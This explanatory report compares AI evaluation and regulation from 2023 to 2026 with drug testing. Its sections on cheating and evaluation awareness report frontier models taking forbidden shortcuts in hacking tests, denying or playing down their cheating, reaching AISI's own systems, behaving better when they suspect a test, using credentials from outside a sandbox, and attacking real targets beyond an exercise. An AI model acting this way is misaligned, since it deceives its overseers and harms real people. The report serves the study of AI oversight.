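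Differences in test set-up still complicate comparisons between models in 2026. OpenAI's model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, accepts that this set-up may reflect how people use the model, but points out that OpenAI's chart compares the result with older models tested under less favourable conditions.

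The number of attempts can matter as much as the set-up. If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Bean and colleagues cite tests in which the highest scores came from answers the model was unlikely to give, so it could solve the tasks but rarely did. A regulator worried about an attacker who can keep trying should look at the chance of success over many attempts, though a business that needs one dependable answer might care about the 5% rate.

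### Whether another laboratory would agree

Government testers have started to write down common procedures. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, makes elicitation experiments part of test design. It also covers writing and running the code, tracking the results and debugging. It applies only to automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. The grader is often another language model, whose own errors can affect the result.

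The network has also run joint exercises. In one, published in 2025, its members tested two models in ten languages and had both people and a language model grade the answers. The human and model grades did not always agree. In a later exercise on AI agents, participants mainly studied problems of method and treated the models' scores as secondary. These exercises help institutes find out why their results differ, but do not yet provide a general estimate of how much two institutes' results are likely to differ when they test the same model.

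Repeating AI tests is also expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, plus 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Researchers could run older benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that rising computing costs and the pace of new releases were putting pressure on evaluators. A model may therefore be replaced before a second laboratory can repeat its tests.

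### Equal scores and unequal work

Even a reproducible test score is of little use if it does not predict how a model performs outside the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on this index. But Epoch also gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on these tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

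*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported an earlier round in October, in which the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Anthropic's newer model was much better at this work than its predecessor and OpenAI's was no better, although both had moved up the index.

Hong and colleagues explain why models' performance on benchmarks differs from their performance at work. Benchmark creators usually want to compare new models with older ones, not with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically for the benchmark. Epoch's own tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects, require a model to gather context and use tools as an employee would.

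Epoch is only one employer, and a different set of tasks gave the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, though they found it bad at software engineering. An overall index can also hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had earlier nearly tied on Epoch's index, with scores of 166 and 164. Lee broke down those scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167.

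Comparing two models with tied scores is a hard test for any index, and this one might still separate strong models from weak ones very well. But the comparison rules out using the overall score to decide what a particular model can do in a particular job. In drug terms, the index is a surrogate endpoint that did not reflect a difference in the outcome. Epoch could find this out because its staff know what good work looks like. It is much harder to test whether danger scores predict real harm.

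### Models that cheat

Even a well-designed test can overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently do so more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

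One test was misconfigured and had no solution. The model kept trying, and eventually set off a security alert by attempting to reach AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage, but a tester who looked only at the score would have missed the episode.

AISI finds cheating by having a second language model read the records and people review transcripts by hand. Asking the tested models whether they cheated is unreliable, because they did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It also reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. AISI warns that pressure to test quickly may leave too little time for the hand review.

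### Models that recognise a test

A molecule acts the same way whether or not it is being observed, but patients and doctors may not, so researchers blind them where they can. An AI model can also react to being tested. Testers would like to blind it too, but a capable model may detect from the task itself that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness.

By late 2026, it had become very common for models to suspect they were being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Help Net Security reported in November that the model more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic said this made its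 real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The figure leaves testers with little evidence about whether the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. In 500 test cases, a rate of 96% would leave only 20 in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test. If it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Some of those 20 might also have to be excluded, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

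Anthropic has tried to measure that unspoken awareness by examining the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators judged awareness to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This is lower than AISI's figure at least partly because it excludes cases where a model suspects a test but acts as it would have anyway. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

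*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a small experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. Its author, peralice, gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, the comparison used one artificial task, and the post calls the findings very tentative. But the design is sound, because it compares the same model on the same task with only the cue changed. A regulator could require developers to run larger versions of it.

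Without such comparisons, a better score is hard to interpret. Help Net Security also reported Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Either better training or a greater tendency to behave well when the model suspects a test would explain the fall. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after an incident that summer, but they disagreed on whether newer models did better because of training or because of test awareness.

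The incident shows that awareness can also make behaviour worse. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and some safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seemed to believe nothing was real.

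### How testing has improved

AI testing is in several ways much better than it was when Apollo complained about it in January 2024. The strongest evidence is AISI's record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Because one institution has tested so many models, outsiders no longer have to piece together trends from each developer's announcements. AISI has also published its failures, including the cheating and the misconfigured test, and after the Mythos 5 incident it stopped enabling internet access by default in hacking tests. The FDA's staff similarly learned from their critiques of old drug trials.

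Testers have also begun to measure problems they had barely considered before. Apollo's 2024 catalogue of open questions covered wording, coverage, statistical significance and elicitation, but not evaluation awareness. Less than three years later, Anthropic was reporting a figure for evaluation awareness, and outsiders were arguing about how to interpret it.

Apollo would probably place this work in its middle stage, when people agree informally on good practice but cannot yet base comprehensive laws on it. The NIST and network documents give advice that evaluators may ignore, and they mostly cover how to run and analyse a test without settling what score should count as safe. Tests of how systems perform in actual use are less mature. Weidinger and colleagues reported that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it. In August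 2026 NIST (2026) introduced a framework called TEVV-Athlon to assess the real-world effects of many kinds of AI system. An earlier NIST pilot, ARIA, combined several types of data into measures of how AI applications perform, but NIST was still developing a way to carry the uncertainty in each measurement through to the final score.

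## Linking AI test results to real harm, 2023 to 2026

A test can accurately measure a model's skill without showing a regulator how much harm that skill will cause. Drug researchers can usually count the harm itself, such as deaths or liver failures, but AI testers mostly measure things that come before harm, such as a model's skills, and have little evidence on how often these lead to harm.

### Ability, tendency and outcome

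Testers use "capability" for what a model can do and "propensity" for what it tends to do when left to choose. A regulator might also want to measure impact, which is what happens in the world when people use the model. For a model that can hack, capability is the share of practice networks it breaks into when told to. Propensity is how often it attacks systems outside its task, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the British exercise. Impact is the number of companies that lose data because of the model. That number also depends on how many criminals use the model, whether its safeguards stop them and how quickly companies fix their software.

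A good result on one safety question is weak evidence about others. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days, mainly to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR did not assess the model's alignment or set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy thresholds.

Impact is the closest of the three to what a drug trial measures, and the hardest to measure for AI. Carpenter and Ezell cite the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. An epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help may be such an event. Carpenter and Ezell also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing so far. A regulator who chose endpoints only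 from past AI incidents would make that mistake.

Even inside a single company, impact is hard to determine. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more internal information than outsiders usually get, but it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A regulator could demand to see such material, but other scientists still could not check the regulator's conclusions.

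### Counting harms that almost never happen

If a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of independent trials, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without the harm | Highest rate still plausible |
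|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A large drug trial has a few thousand patients, so it can rule out only fairly common harms. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it kills none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial. Once licensed, it would kill about 100 of the first million patients. Drug regulators accept this limit because the injuries happen one patient at a time. Doctors can report them, and the maker or the regulator can withdraw the drug, as Bayer did with cerivastatin.

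AI testers are better placed than drug researchers to measure frequent, limited harms. A developer could run 3 million automated conversations and count how often a model recommends a dangerous dose. But the resulting rate applies to real use only if the conversations resemble it. Attackers do not choose requests at random, and they reuse any that work. Testers must also be able to recognise the harm, and they cannot observe one such as an epidemic in a simulated conversation.

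Waiting for real events is no better. If forecasters put the chance of a catastrophic outbreak at 0.3% a year, it would take about 1,000 years without an outbreak to show that the true figure was lower. For catastrophes, a regulator therefore has to measure a step toward the harm and judge how much that step matters.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the most studied step is whether an untrained person can do dangerous laboratory work with a model's help. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result did not show that a beginner could use the model's answers in a laboratory.

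Earlier wet-lab studies of whether AI helps novices had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices.

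Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teachers. Their tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The primary endpoint was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

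Much of the trial's method came from medicine. The researchers registered its design in advance and wrote their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the graders did not know which participants had used AI.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
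| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (*P* = 0.059). Participants with AI also got further through the work, as a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial does not show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the primary endpoint, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

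A small, careless drug trial will probably fail to show that the drug works, and the FDA will refuse to approve it. But if a regulator approved every AI model for which a trial found no significant uplift, a small, careless trial would help the company get approval. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require the whole uncertainty interval for uplift to fall below a limit. The FDA did something similar in 2008, when it told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an increase of more than 80% in heart risk before approval. With a limit of twofold uplift, the models in the Active Site trial would have failed, although the people using them succeeded slightly less often than the people without them.

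The choice of endpoint can also reverse the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, using models of about the same generation. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. Even so, a regulator would have found a large danger by relying on written problems and none by relying on completed laboratory work.

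The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with untrained users may therefore underestimate what a more skilful user could get from the same model. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

### How soon a result goes out of date

Some people took the Active Site result as evidence that beginners lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot could supply. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports that 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials for the DNA task, and that the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But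 many had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded.

Among those who had chosen correctly, 21% succeeded on the original count and 41% on the new one, so poor advice had caused many failures that looked like clumsiness, though some of the people who received it might have failed anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might find more uplift, but better advice in a transcript does not prove that beginners would succeed with it.

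Results from a drug trial go out of date far more slowly than those from an AI trial because the molecule stays the same. Companies launched four new frontier models while the AI trial was running, according to one co-author's lessons from it, published by METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is cheap by the standards of drug development, and the co-author thinks the shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money.

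The co-author proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on each new model. This requires that a model's safeguards can be tightened if a later trial finds a danger, so it would not work for a model that anyone can download. Trials of whether AI helps experts design new weapons would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established measure of success for novel research.

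### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

A regulator would still need to know how much a given uplift in the laboratory raises the risk of an epidemic. Researchers cannot observe that relationship, so they have asked people to estimate it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results came out. Respondents were asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

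The respondents' median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned that the trial had found no significant effect. Their median was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. On these estimates, a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk.

This is the kind of link that a surrogate endpoint needs, but it is based on opinion. The same respondents had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. The middle half of the first outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second survey, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they were right.

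### Programmers who felt faster

Expert opinion is easier to check in software, because researchers can time each job. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR in which sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real jobs on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each job whether the programmer could use AI.

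| Estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured slowdown had a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. It applied to experts working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools, and Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slowed everyone down. The result supports a broader caution about testimonials, because even after weeks of using the tools, the programmers misjudged whether the tools had saved them time, much as doctors misjudged encainide.

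METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial worked about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The newcomers worked 4% faster, and that interval also included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some programmers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

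So the control group began to disappear as AI became popular. METR surveyed people instead, and in the results it published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

In November METR piloted a study with no unaided comparison group. Every participant worked on the same programming problem, using one of two models assigned at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

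Drug researchers often compare a new drug with an existing one in the same way. The design suits AI too, but a regulator who used only such comparisons could miss the cumulative increase in uplift. If each new model could provide up to 20% more uplift than the one before, five approvals in a row could raise uplift to about 2.5 times its original level without any single increase looking alarming.

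### Thresholds in place of endpoints

AI companies have had to make release decisions without an agreed endpoint for catastrophe. The largest have used capability thresholds, in which a dangerous ability serves as a surrogate for the harm. A company describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, chooses tests that should warn of it, and commits to certain safeguards before releasing a model that has it.

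The thresholds differ in ways that could change a decision. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual drift that comes from comparing each model only with the last. Anthropic's threshold at the time was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education both to obtain a weapon and to deploy it. Neither threshold is numerical, and Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how much help to a novice is too much.

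Companies have also disagreed about which dangers to include in their frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its categories in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

A threshold needs a default rule for unclear test results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices, which had found notable uplift, contributed to the decision. The 1938 drug law similarly let officials refuse a drug whose safety was uncertain, but Anthropic was applying a rule it had written and could change. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

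Outside evaluators cannot always tell whether a model has passed a capability threshold. In November 2026, METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said this judgment was uncertain. It assessed the model's abilities mainly from one programming contest and from Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

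### Arguing that a model is safe

With a safety case, the developer offers an argument where a drug company would offer a measured outcome. It states a claim, such as that releasing a model will not cause a mass-casualty attack, divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- The model is too weak to cause the disaster.
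- Outside controls would stop it.
- The model would not cause the disaster even though it could.
- Other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The first depends on capability tests and becomes unavailable as models improve. The third depends on propensity tests, which are hard to interpret when models detect that they are being tested.

A safety case can make a very rare harm easier to study by dividing it into steps that can be tested separately. Suppose an attack can succeed only if a model agrees to a harmful request, a filter fails to block the answer, and staff fail to notice the user. The developer tests each safeguard 300 times without a failure, so each probably fails less than once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards will fail together less than once in a million attempts. The developer needs 900 trials to reach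 this estimate, rather than the 3 million needed to test the whole attack directly.

The confidence that all three limits hold is about 86%, not 95%, but the assumption of independence matters much more. A request disguised as ordinary medical research may get past the model, the filter and the staff for the same reason. If the safeguards always fail together, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

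Reviewers would need to know enough to find the weak assumption, as Kelsey did in the thalidomide file. In early 2026, a developer might have cited the Active Site trial to argue that beginners would remain unable to make a virus because they lacked hands-on skill. The argument would have looked well supported to a reviewer who had not read the trial's notebooks.

### Whether hacking is already measurable

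Some advocates of licensing would start with a danger that is easier to test. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking ability can support a binding threshold now, because a software weakness either exists or doesn't, and testers can see whether the model exploits it. It considers this far less contested than whether a model could encourage self-harm or help someone build a bioweapon. It calls on the US government to make its planned pre-release review compulsory. That review would be based on a classified hacking benchmark. The article's author works for the director of a New York University centre who had proposed FDA-style review of AI.

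The argument is sound with respect to capability. A hacking test doesn't require novices, a harmless substitute for the dangerous material or an eight-week trial. Testers can repeat it thousands of times on the same software, and another laboratory can check the result.

A model's successful attack on a practice network does not settle how much hacking ability is too much. Companies use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, so a more capable model could lead to more successful attacks or fewer. That depends partly on whether attackers or defenders get access first and how quickly users install repairs. The practice attack is useful evidence, as killing bacteria in a dish is for an antibiotic, but neither test measures what happens to people.

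As with other capability tests, failing a hacking test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a criminal may have better tools than the testers or make more attempts. A law could sensibly use a hacking test to require safeguards for models that score above a set level, but a low score would be a poor reason to exempt a model from every other check.

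## Government review of AI models before the tests are settled, 2023 to 2026

Governments began examining frontier models before testers had agreed on methods. Britain opened the first public testing institute in November 2023, the United States followed a few months later, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Officials have mostly tested models by agreement with developers, required reports, or taken powers to act once a model is on sale. They have seldom had to decide before a release whether a model was safe enough.

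### Staff and powers

The British institute, AISI, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and about £66 million a year in funding. It tests models that developers agree to give it, and it cannot block a release. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also tests models by agreement with developers. In 2024, Congress allotted up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. The FDA charged about $4.7 million to review one new drug application with clinical data in the 2026 financial year, so two applications bring in nearly as much as that maximum.

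The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding and industrial policy. Its legal powers are much wider than those of the other two. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

| Body | Staff or money | Power over a release |
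|---|---|---|
| FDA drug centre | More than 5,000 staff before the layoffs of 2025 | Can refuse approval |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year | None |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, across many tasks | Can restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

AISI is much smaller than the FDA, but it also has far fewer products to examine. It reported on more than 30 systems over two years, or about 15 a year, with roughly seven technical staff for each. Around 1960, each FDA medical officer had more than 30 new files a year. This comparison overstates AISI's testing capacity, since many of its staff do research instead of testing. Even so, a country can probably afford enough staff to review a handful of developers. Britain already has the testers but has not given them a veto. If Congress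 gave CAISI a veto but kept its budget at the 2024 level, CAISI would have too few testers to support it.

### Europe's late standards

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or controls a medical device. The Act sets broad requirements for these systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy and effective human oversight, and leaves the measurable details to technical standards. If a company follows an official standard, regulators presume that it has met the requirements that standard covers.

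In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. The main standards were still unfinished in late 2025, and most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The bodies' committees work by consensus, and they had little settled practice to write down on subjects such as bias and human oversight.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, and by a final date at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than under the original law. They will apply to AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices, from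 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

The Commission's first proposal would have made regulation legally conditional on a mature testing science. It would also have given standards writers, many of whom work for the companies concerned, some control over when the law took effect. With fixed dates, the duties begin whether or not the standards committees have finished. Until those dates, a company can sell most high-risk systems without meeting the duties.

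The Act already provided for missing standards. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards bodies are late. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, a developer may assess its own product only if it has applied official standards in full. Otherwise an outside body must assess it, so a missing standard leads to more scrutiny of these systems.

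The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models started on time, in August 2025. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Like the 1938 drug law's phrase about reasonably applicable tests, this wording can require more of developers as methods improve. Few standardised protocols existed, so the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, written by independent experts with comments from developers and others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the code decide for themselves what levels of risk are unacceptable and test their models against those levels. They send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, but do not have to wait for a reply.

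The EU postponed its rules for hiring software, which is fairly easy to test, but kept to its timetable for frontier models, where the tests are weakest. This was mostly because the high-risk rules, which cover hiring software, required more. They depended on detailed standards that a company could be measured against. For frontier models, the EU accepted each developer's own account of its risks and kept the power to intervene later.

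China, by contrast, made release depend on a test. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment and registration before offering many chatbots to the Chinese public. A technical document published in 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee sets the pass marks. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. Much of the testing concerns banned political content, and the state decides which answers are acceptable. The state could therefore set an endpoint and a decision rule without research into whether the scores predict harm, but a regulator worried about epidemics would need that research.

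### The American order of June 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that AI models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". His remark led Thierer and Chilson to renew their attack on licensing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June took almost the opposite approach to the one Hassett had described.

According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order sets up a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government limited access for up to 30 days before release, and to help choose trusted partners who also get early access. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

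Thirty days is enough for automated hacking tests but not for an eight-week trial like Active Site's, so the order's narrow focus on hacking fits the time available.

Because the benchmark is secret, a developer that disputed its model's classification could not easily run the test again.

Early access is useful even if officials do not know how much hacking ability is too much. If trusted partners get a model a few weeks before everyone else, they can use it to repair their systems before attackers have it. The order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can find software weaknesses, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the repairs.

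The government also had means of control outside the voluntary system. Anthropic's Claude Fable later went offline for weeks because of export controls, in the case the Cato Institute criticised for its lack of any stated standard. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain technology goes abroad. The 2018 statute behind it exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. The government could therefore decline to require licensing in its June order and still stop a model under a law written for another purpose.

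Upjohn could take the FDA to court over Panalba, and the agency had to respond by defining good evidence in writing. An official acting under export controls faces much less pressure to do so. This is a disadvantage of informal control, largely regardless of whether the official was right about the model.

The White House has also begun to require outside checks. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a task force on superintelligence that Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. When the task force set this deadline, no federal statute defined what the auditors had to know, which methods they should use or what would count as failing.

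The Institute for Security and Technology had described this kind of problem in June, in a critique of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI. The institute argues that the duties listed in the framework are later steps in a sequence, and that OpenAI left out the early ones. The framework's severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and test for models that the government buys all rely on methods that do not yet exist. On this argument, a legislature that orders an audit before anyone has worked out how to do one will receive a report but may learn little from it.

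### Licensing the testers

The bills in Congress deal with the lack of testing methods in different ways. The FRONTIER Act would leave the problem to private testers and license those testers instead of the models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

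The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

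The verification system would work as follows.

1. An organisation that wants a licence sends the Commerce Department a plan. It proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date.
2. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, grants the licence after finding that the organisation is independent of the industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.
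3. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The review covers models that the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.
4. The verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.

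Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The model stays on sale, although a verifier must tell the government within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, the drug itself could lose its licence because of new testing methods.

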